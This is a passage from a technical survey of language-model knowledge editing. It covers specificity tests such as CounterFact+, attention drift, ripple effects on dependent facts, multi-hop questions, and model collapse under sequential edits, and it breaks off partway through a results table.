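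### CounterFact+: stating the edit first

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) describe a problem they call "loud facts". They edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. The model then also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the Louvre had been mentioned earlier in the text.

CounterFact+, a harder version of the benchmark, measures this by putting the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt. The Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. The equivalent in the travel program would be to look up the tower and then the Louvre, and the first lookup would not affect the second.

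They also introduced a measure that takes every possible next token into account. If $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ in the original model and $P^*(w)$ its probability in the edited model, the neighborhood KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It grows when the edited model assigns a low probability to tokens that the original model considered likely, so it would register a shift from Paris to the Vatican. The results for single edits to GPT-J were as follows:

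| Method | Neighborhood score, standard → edit stated first | KL divergence in millionths, standard → edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 → 63 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 → 54 | 3.2 → 5.2 |
| ROME | 79 → 33 | 3.5 → 18 |
| MEMIT | 82 → 40 | 0.92 → 9.9 |

Stating the edit first multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT. The neighborhood scores fell by 46 points for ROME and 42 for MEMIT. The unedited model also lost 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just processed, so editing accounts for only part of these drops. It is fairer to compare models given the same prompts. On that comparison, ROME scored 30 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 23. In GPT-2 XL, the gap for ROME was 38 points. Fine-tuning did best on this test, although its edits carry over poorly to paraphrases.

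The absolute KL values cannot be right under the formula as written. On the same prompts, the unedited GPT-J gave the old answer a probability 11 percentage points higher than the new one on average, and after ROME edits the new answer's probability was 12 points higher. A shift that large requires an average divergence of at least 0.026, more than a thousand times the reported value. Perhaps the code averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case ROME's divergence would be about 0.9 and the ratios would still hold.

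### Attention drift

The edited statement makes such a difference because it contains the subject's name. The edited layer outputs its new value at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", and attention can then carry "English" to the end of the prompt, even when the question is about Montesquieu.

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that after an edit, some attention heads take far too much of their input from the edited subject, which they call attention drift. They used two tests on 1,683 single edits. One states the edit first, as in CounterFact+. The other asks about a different property of the same subject. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may answer "New York" when asked what color the tower is. They had GPT-4 remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. An edit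 that makes someone Canadian could reasonably change their birthplace, for example, but not their gender.

Three experiments on ROME edits in GPT-J support the explanation. In the first, Wang and colleagues copied parts of the edited model's computation into the original model, using prompts that began by stating the edit. Editing had lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.3 points. Copying the outputs of six neighboring attention layers reproduced up to 3.7 points of that drop, even though ROME doesn't change any attention weights. In the second, they found that the size of the shift in attention correlated with the probability of the wrong answer, at 0.49 when the edit came first and 0.62 for questions about other properties. In the third, they restored the original attention pattern in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, which reduced the probability of the wrong answer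 by 54 percent in one test and 90 percent in the other. The third result is the strongest evidence because it shows that the shift in attention causes many of the errors.

The likely origin is ROME's search for a value. The search rewards any vector that makes the new answer probable, including one that attention heads pick up whatever the prompt asks. Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search:

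$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j,\,l,\,h} D_{KL}\left(A_{l,h}(x_j) \,\|\, A_{l,h}^{z}(x_j)\right)$$

$A_{l,h}(x_j)$ is the attention distribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ of the original model, measured from the last token of the edit prompt when the prompt follows the random beginning $x_j$. $A_{l,h}^{z}(x_j)$ is the same distribution with the trial value $z$ in place. The sum covers all $N$ beginnings and all layers, but only the heads that, with $z$ in place, attend to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did in the original model. Restraining only these heads worked better than restraining all of them.

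The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the desired answer, meaning the new one for paraphrases and the true one in the other columns:

| Model | Method | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Edit stated first | Other property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 17.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 96.4 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
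| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95.5 | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with SADR | 93.2 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 9.5 | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.5 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME with SADR | 96.9 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |

The last column shows the worst damage, and SADR repairs only a small part of it. The neighborhood column alone would make all these edits look nearly harmless. Wang and colleagues suspect that edits also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which is plausible because ROME's new value isn't limited to one relation.

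SADR also weakens edits on paraphrases more than the paraphrase scores indicate. Adding it to ROME in GPT-J lowered the average probability of the new answer on paraphrases from about 77 to 54 percent. The score hardly changed because the new answer usually remained more probable than the old one.

Holmov and colleagues go further and argue that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through excessive attention. In GPT-2 XL, they found that the layer ROME edits pushed the model toward the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushes toward an original one. When they switched off the weights that edits depend on before attempting new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. If they are right, making a method like ROME fully specific would also make it less effective.

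Wang and colleagues found more mixed evidence. In an experiment with 100 edits, they prevented the search from using changes in attention as a shortcut. About half of the facts still reached a probability above 95 percent, so those edits didn't need it. Among the rest, the success rate dropped from 98 to 71 percent. Specificity improved in both groups but remained below that of the unedited model. Holmov and colleagues' intervention can also remove a tenth or more of the edited layer's weights, which might hinder editing for other reasons.

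### What the unedited model already gets wrong

The tests so far compare the edited model with an unedited one. Many published specificity scores instead compare the edited model's answers with those listed in a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works by testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any editing. They sampled 2,000 zsRE specificity questions, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and had GPT-5 nano judge whether the model's answers agreed with the dataset's.

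Before editing, the model agreed with the dataset in only about 33 percent of cases. In the other two thirds, the test checks whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model never showed. Even when the model agreed with the dataset, it reproduced the listed answer token for token in only 0.5 percent of cases. Exact matching counts "MIT" as wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

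Specificity scores can be low even when an edit does no damage. A score of 25 percent, for example, is not evidence of damage if the unedited model also scores 25 percent. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that specificity on zsRE is close to zero under strict token matching because models rarely answer in the expected format. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that accuracy-based scores are usually below 30 percent, and instead counts the answers that stay the same after an edit.

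High scores can be just as misleading. With teacher forcing, Llama 3 got 40.6 percent of tokens right on the zsRE questions where its answer matched the dataset's and 37.6 percent on those where it didn't. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer, so after "Massachusetts" a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without any information about the person in question. CounterFact's comparison of two answers is even more lenient. On neighborhood prompts where the unedited model's answer disagreed with the dataset, it gave the listed answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer 81.2 percent of the time, so a method can score above 80 percent on facts that the model doesn't have.

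General exams have a similar weakness. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most edited models scored about the same as the unedited one on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Questions written to test specificity showed clearer differences between methods.

### Comparing the model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the listed answers and comparing the model's predictions before and after editing. One of their measures is the KL divergence at the last token of the question, for which they claim no novelty. The other is easier to interpret. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens before editing and $S_k^*$ the same set afterward, then

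$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

If four of the five most likely tokens are still in the top five after the edit, the overlap is 80 percent. When only the top token is compared ($k = 1$), the average overlap over many questions is the share of questions for which the most likely token stays the same. A larger $k$ also detects changes among the other likely tokens.

To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in one batch and varied $\lambda$. This parameter sets how strongly MEMIT preserves old associations, and its usual value is 15,000.

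| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: old answer preferred | CounterFact: same top token | zsRE: tokens correct | zsRE: same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual scores barely change when protection varies ten-thousandfold, while the overlap falls steadily as protection weakens. These figures are for 2,000 edits at once, so they are little evidence of the damage from one. Yao and colleagues' finding that answers on zsRE stayed nearly unchanged is better evidence for single edits, at least when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject.

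The overlap can also make harmless changes look like damage. On zsRE, the edited models got more tokens right than the unedited one. This is probably because 2,000 edits with short answers made Llama 3 answer in the dataset's format, since editing other facts can't have taught it who was in *Hacksaw Ridge*. If an answer used to begin with "The" and now begins with a name, the top token has changed, but the model's knowledge may not have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction at one position doesn't capture everything about an answer. A judge that compared the meaning of complete answers before and after editing would avoid this problem but would take more resources.

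Any before-and-after measure also favors methods that change very little. WISE, which keeps its corrections outside the original weights, preserved the top token on 97.7 percent of CounterFact's specificity prompts, but only 18 percent of its edits succeeded. Among methods that do change the model's answers, the overlap can distinguish some that score about the same on the usual test. MEMIT and AlphaEdit had almost the same CounterFact score (87.7 and 87.2), but MEMIT preserved the top token on 76.8 percent of prompts and AlphaEdit on 71.2 percent, even though AlphaEdit was designed to keep old knowledge intact.

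## Do facts that follow from the edit change with it?

If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, it would be in Italy, the nearest famous sights would include the Colosseum, and a visitor at the Louvre would need a plane or a long train ride to reach it. Its height and builder would stay the same. A model edited to place the tower in Rome should get both groups of facts right.

How much of this the travel program manages by itself depends on how its programmers wrote it:

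```python
city["Eiffel Tower"] = "Rome"
country = country_of[city["Eiffel Tower"]]    # now Italy
brochure = "See the Eiffel Tower in Paris!"   # still Paris
```

The country comes from the shared table, but the brochure contains its own copy of the city, which somebody has to find and change separately. Most experiments suggest that a language model's facts behave more like the brochure's copy.

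### Six kinds of test

Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to measure whether facts that follow from an edit change with it (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). They report about 5,000 edits, but the groups they describe add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata knowledge base, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions of six kinds. Their main example is an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

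| Criterion | After the edit to Prince | Equivalent for the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | The tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I (a further fact about the new answer) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II (a route to the subject through something else) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Gustave Eiffel's most famous structure is in Rome |
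| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | None, as the tower has one location |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | The tower's height is the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that depended on facts the model had recalled correctly beforehand. Failures therefore can't be blamed on a failed edit or a gap in the model's knowledge. Other names for the subject caused little trouble, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. On four of the other criteria, GPT-2 XL did much worse (averages over the three groups of edits, in percent):

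| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The last column covers facts about the same subject that should not have changed. After the edits, most of these came out wrong, and so did most of the facts that should have changed.

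ROME edits to GPT-J scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for random subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

The best results came from leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with the new fact, as in "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower were in Rome". On the random edits, this raised Llama 7B's average over all six criteria to 82.5 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for ROME. So a capable enough model can often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older GPT-J scored 26.1 percent on RippleEdits with the same kind of prompt, compared with 48.4 percent for ROME.

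The two approaches also fail differently. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from Llama for each approach. With the fact in the prompt, 71 percent were noncommittal, such as "unknown", and 18 percent were wrong names or unrelated text. After ROME edits, 45 percent were noncommittal and 34.5 percent were wrong names or unrelated text. The original answer was the least common kind of error in both cases, so when a ripple effect fails, the user usually gets something worse than outdated information.

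### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, looked at longer chains of two to four facts. One of their questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar, then to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact, asked each question in three wordings and counted the answer as correct if any of the three succeeded. The results for GPT-J, in percent, were:

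| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Whole question, answered directly | Whole question, answered step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

ROME's 7.4 percent should be compared with 40.5 percent, because even the unedited model often fails to combine facts that it can recall one at a time. Editing still causes a large loss. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods "hard code" a fact instead of integrating it with the model's other knowledge.

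Having the model write out the intermediate answers helped ROME most, presumably because each step then becomes a simple question about one fact. On a second set of questions, built from real changes between 2021 and 2023, this approach brought MEND to 38.2 percent, compared with 46.8 for the unedited model and only 4.8 for MEMIT. Most of these changes concern who holds a political office, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at editing such relations.

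Why is the direct answer so hard? He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested an explanation based on the order of the layers. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" in one go, a model first has to arrive at the Burj Khalifa and then look up its country in a later layer. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain but writes this into an early layer, the computation has already passed that layer by the time the building's identity is available. He and colleagues call this "hopping too late". They made ROME edits to GPT-J at different depths, and also wrote the same fact into several layers at once:

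| Layers edited | Correct when the edit changes the first step | Correct when it changes the second step | Neighborhood score on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Consistent with the explanation, early edits work better for the first step and late edits for the second, although late edits are weak in general because they carry over poorly to other wordings. Six copies raised the average of the two columns from 16.1 to 31.6 percent, entirely through the second step. They also ruined the model for most other purposes, as the neighborhood score collapsed and the generated text became very repetitive. A programmer could paste the same constant into six places without affecting the neighboring constants.

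He and colleagues found another cause, unrelated to depth. After an edit to the first step, the model often stops at the edited answer and gives the name of the building instead of its country. With layer 5 edited, this blocked 30 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been right, compared with 3 percent in the unedited model. With six copies, it blocked 56 percent.

Worked examples in the prompt can largely solve the problem without editing the weights. Zhao and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B the new fact and five examples, each with a question, the intermediate steps and the answer. The model then answered 87.3 percent of the MQuAKE questions on invented facts correctly, compared with 12.2 percent after ROME edits. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they taught the model the form of the test as well as how to reason from the fact.

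### Relations read backward

Reversed questions are a special case of logical generalization. Xu and colleagues showed that weight edits to Llama 3 almost never carried over to reversed questions. Some relations, however, don't have a single reverse answer. "What did Kafka write?" has many correct answers, so a model that fails to name *The Trial* hasn't made a mistake. For such relations, Xu and colleagues ask only yes-or-no questions. Likewise, the tower edit could reasonably be tested with "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" but not with "Name a landmark in Rome."

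In October 2026, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reported much better results for models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text. Its method trains the edit on several partly masked versions of one statement. Some hide the new answer, which the model must supply from the subject, and others hide the subject, which the model must supply from the new answer. Accuracy on Xu and colleagues' reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in one model and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in another, while published editors for ordinary left-to-right models gain less than three points. This helps users, but the method writes the reverse fact as a second association rather than having the model derive it from the forward one.

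Kim and colleagues found that in models that represented relations much like matrices, an edit to one fact also changed other facts that logically depended on it, while models without this structure became inconsistent. Their result suggests that some failures to update dependent facts come from how a model has organized its knowledge, and that a better editing method would not fix them.

### Similar gradients

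Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that a change spreads to facts that the model stores in similar weights, whether or not they are logically related. To measure this, they take a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$ ("Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", "United States") and a related fact $y$ ("Leonardo DiCaprio speaks", "English"). For each, they compute the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the weights. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

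$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Basic calculus explains why it might matter. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights alters the probability of $a_y$ by approximately

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

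If $\Delta\theta$ lies along the gradient for $x$, this product is proportional to GradSim. An edit that makes "United States" less likely then also makes "English" less likely if the gradients are similar. But if the edit changes DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the model should switch to "Arabic", and a lower probability for "English" doesn't guarantee that.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, and compared GradSim with how well the edited models handled the consequences tested in RippleEdits. They measured this by how often sampled answers were correct and by how much the probability of the correct new answer rose. The correlation was positive throughout and reached 0.85. However, the data points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between the clusters may account for part of the correlation.

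Three kinds of failure fit the theory to varying degrees:

- After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so the two moved together.
- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models often answered "Syria". The gradient for this wrong answer was closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
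- Edits in one language hardly affected answers in another. In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, similarity between the two languages was mostly near zero.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to low similarity, but similarity was high in the first case. The reading that fits all three cases is that high similarity makes a fact change and low similarity leaves it unchanged, and either outcome can be wrong.

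One of Qin and colleagues' own results is evidence against the strong form of the theory, in which similarity alone determines which facts change. On the questions whose answers should have stayed the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in probability. The strong form predicts that the more similar of these facts would be damaged more. Qin and colleagues also say that they have not shown a causal relationship.

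Further evidence is mixed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, tracked about 30,000 facts and report that edits mainly disturb facts with similar internal vectors, even those with no chain of relations to the edited fact. But after 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, their measure of disturbance was practically the same for the facts most similar to the edited ones (981) as for those with no similarity link (995), probably because the edits had by then damaged the model as a whole. Similarity looks useful for predicting which facts that follow from an edit will change with it, but it is less proven as an explanation of the side effects.

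### Generating the consequences first

If a model won't derive the consequences of an edit, an editor can work them out beforehand and write them in as well. This is how Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, approach the problem. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Search Wikidata for regular patterns, such as that a person's mother is usually the spouse of the person's father. This produced 3,120 candidate rules.
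2. Ask the language model whether each rule is generally true, and keep about 180 of those that pass.
3. For a new edit, apply the matching rules. If Alice's father is now Carol, the program asks the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and adds the edit (Alice, mother, Mary).
4. Make the original edit and the derived ones together, with an existing method such as MEMIT.

For the tower, a rule that a landmark is in the same country as its city would add the edit to Italy.

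With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, logical generalization on RippleEdits rose from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. A variant that corrects this, MEMIT-Merge, kept the rate at 98.2. Dong and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt supplies any outside fact that a question depends on, such as where a university is. For MEMIT-Merge, the scores in percent were:

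| | Logical generalization | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Edit alone | 19.3 | 33.2 |
| With ChainEdit | 61.5 | 39.5 |
| Edit alone, connecting fact in the prompt | 33.1 | 68.4 |
| With ChainEdit, connecting fact in the prompt | 67.6 | 69.9 |

Two-step questions and logical generalization improve with different remedies. The main difficulty with two-step questions is bringing in the connecting fact, and ChainEdit does little to help with that. Logical generalization stays poor even when the prompt includes the connecting fact, and improves mainly when someone writes the conclusion into the weights.

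ChainEdit is like a script that updates each copy of a constant but misses copies in places it wasn't told to search. Dong and colleagues chose rules for the relations that RippleEdits tests, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. A rule that is usually true will sometimes produce a false edit, as will a wrong answer from the model about Carol's spouse. The number of derived edits may grow exponentially as rules are added. Nobody has yet shown a weight-editing method that reliably handles long chains and unforeseen consequences while leaving the rest of the model intact.

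### When the right answer is unclear

Some consequences of an edit can't be determined without further information. Suppose an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, but they have different fathers on record. Either Alice's father should change to match Carol's, or Carol's should change to match Alice's. Dong and colleagues note that both updates satisfy the rule that siblings share a father equally well. Their system can represent both options, but a user or another program has to choose between them.

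*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty is general. Philosophers have studied for decades how a rational person should revise beliefs when new information contradicts them, but they haven't agreed on how to decide which old beliefs to give up. For example, someone who learned that Obama and Trudeau were compatriots could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. An edit request such as "The Space Needle is in London" gives no source, evidence or reason, which a person would use to decide what else to reconsider.

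An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves open how it got there. If workers moved it last year, it was still built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, and old photographs of Paris still show it. If it has always been in Rome, either the fair was there too or the tower had some other purpose. The tower's country is Italy in both cases, which is why benchmarks test facts of this kind. Scores on RippleEdits and MQuAKE are therefore meaningful, but they cover the consequences that people can easily agree on.

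To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They trained a small language model (83 million weights) on sentences about 100,000 facts, in which some properties made others more likely. For example, where people studied influenced what they did for a living. A statistical model of the same data then calculated what a rational reader should believe after each edit:

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

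Researchers edited the language model with a restricted form of fine-tuning, and it learned the new school every time. But when an edit should have changed the person's most likely job, the language model gave the statistical model's top answer only 1 percent of the time.

How bad this result is depends on the standard used to judge it. The formula predicts a person's job from their school alone and gives no special weight to sentences that state the job, even though the language model had memorized those sentences. Someone who had repeatedly been told that a person was a Hollywood producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that the person had attended a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical models would also be defensible, so the correct outcome of an edit is partly a matter of choice, even in a world built to test edits.

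In the travel program, the programmers have already decided which values are computed from the city and change with it, and which are stored separately and stay the same until someone edits them. A ROME request contains only a prompt, a subject and a new answer, so it can't specify whether the tower moved to Rome or was always there.

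## What happens to a model after hundreds or thousands of edits?

The travel program would run just as well after a thousand changes to its table of landmarks as after one. A model kept current by editing would also have to work well after many edits, because facts change constantly. In 2024, several groups found that repeated weight edits ruin a model, sometimes after only a few dozen. Newer methods allow more edits before this happens, but how many more depends on the model and on how the tester applies the edits.

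### A single edit that ruins the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make GPT-J say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. When they asked the edited model for a story, it produced a long row of brackets. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61 percent to zero. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, it did little better than guessing.

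Running such tests after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues looked for a quicker warning sign. They chose perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that split its probability equally among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50, about the same as unedited GPT-J. Yang and colleagues produced 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to roughly 50,000, and found that scores on general tests fell as perplexity rose. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000.

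By this standard, single ROME edits from CounterFact ruined GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21. Each count is fewer than one in 250 of the dataset's edits, so the problem had not shown up in averages over many edits. In the two GPT models, the subject of a destructive edit was usually one common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France" or "Xbox". In Llama 2, it was usually a name ending in a period, such as "Bandai Co., Ltd."

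Specificity scores can miss this kind of damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got full marks for specificity, but the model's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275. Another edit changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto and scored zero for specificity, but perplexity stayed at 68 and the model still did well on a general test.

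Yang and colleagues then made 107 of these dangerous edits in a row and, for comparison, 107 ordinary ones. Ten of the twelve combinations of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 dangerous edits. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT was one of the two that did not collapse, but only 23 of its 107 edits had worked. Ordinary edits made with ROME barely harmed Llama 2, but those made with MEMIT raised its perplexity from 37 to 100 and cut its score on Natural Questions from 18.6 to 1.2 percent. Fine-tuning and MEND ruined Llama 2 with either set of edits.

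### Slow decline, then sudden failure

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied longer sequences of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one edit at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact edits. About every ten edits, they checked whether the earlier edits still worked and how well the model did on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

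At first, nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the four tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget almost everything it had been taught and fail all four tasks, and new edits no longer worked reliably. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. It did just as much damage when they applied it first, to an unedited model, so it is probably the same kind of edit that Yang and colleagues found.

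MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When GPT-J was edited one fact at a time, it failed suddenly after about 1,400 edits, and until then it had forgotten only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. GPT-J also maintained its performance on the language tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. The edit that broke a model under MEMIT did not do the same harm to an unedited model, which suggests that the damage had accumulated. Models edited with MEND forgot earlier edits almost at once, and fine-tuned models retained only a handful at a time.

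In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Gu, Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B with facts from zsRE and gave the models eight tasks, including arithmetic problems, summaries and dialogue. A single edit with a method based on knowledge neurons reduced scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated but declined overall as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, even a single update usually did more damage when it contained more facts.

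In other tests, these older methods damaged models after even fewer edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports severe losses after 10 to 20 MEND edits, with larger models losing more from the same number of edits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which used medical facts, MEMIT reduced a Llama model's score on trivia questions from 51.9 to zero within 100 edits, while AlphaEdit kept it at 48.4.

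### Half a million real changes

Most of these experiments inserted false statements, which might damage a model more than true ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) used real changes instead. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. The five models they tested got about 82 percent of the questions wrong before any updates.

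Thede and colleagues found that ROME, a revised version of ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed on Llama 2 7B within the first few hundred updates. Wikidata supplied about 122,000 usable changes in April 2024, so a few hundred updates cover roughly two hours of changes. WISE didn't collapse, but after 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to the level before editing. Over the full set, all the editing methods did worse than retrieval, which looks up stored facts and adds them to the prompt. They also did no better than LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so their results don't show how far newer methods have raised the limit.

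### Damage that a general test can miss

An edited model may do well on general tests and still have lost an ability that users depend on. Many models answer using retrieved documents, some of which are out of date or wrong. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether a thousand edits change how a model treats documents about facts that were not edited.

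Suppose that a model remembers the Louvre as being in Paris, and a passage in the prompt places it in Lyon. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, Anand compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$M(q, c) = \log P(y_{alt} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{mem} \mid q, c)$$

Here $y_{mem}$ is the remembered answer (Paris) and $y_{alt}$ the alternative (Lyon). A positive $M$ means the model favors the alternative, and the distance from zero measures the strength of its preference. Each question came with four kinds of passage: one agreed with the model's memory, one presented the alternative as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain falsehood, and one backed it with an unsupported appeal to authority. None of the questions shared a subject with any edit. In the main test, Anand used 174 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly and confidently before editing.

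The average of $M$ turned out to be a poor summary, because shifts in opposite directions canceled out. A more useful measure comes from letting the model answer only when it is confident. If $r(s)$ is the error rate among the share $s$ of decisions in which $M$ is farthest from zero, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(s)\, ds$$

A low AURC means that the model makes few mistakes when it is confident. Multiplying every $M$ by the same number doesn't change the AURC, so the AURC rises only if editing changes which decisions the model gets right or is confident about.

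Random noise served as the main control. Anand added noise to the same layers, in an amount that matched the size of the edits, and then repeated this at five strengths to see how much harm general damage would do. The results for Qwen after 1,000 CounterFact edits were:

| Change to the weights | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
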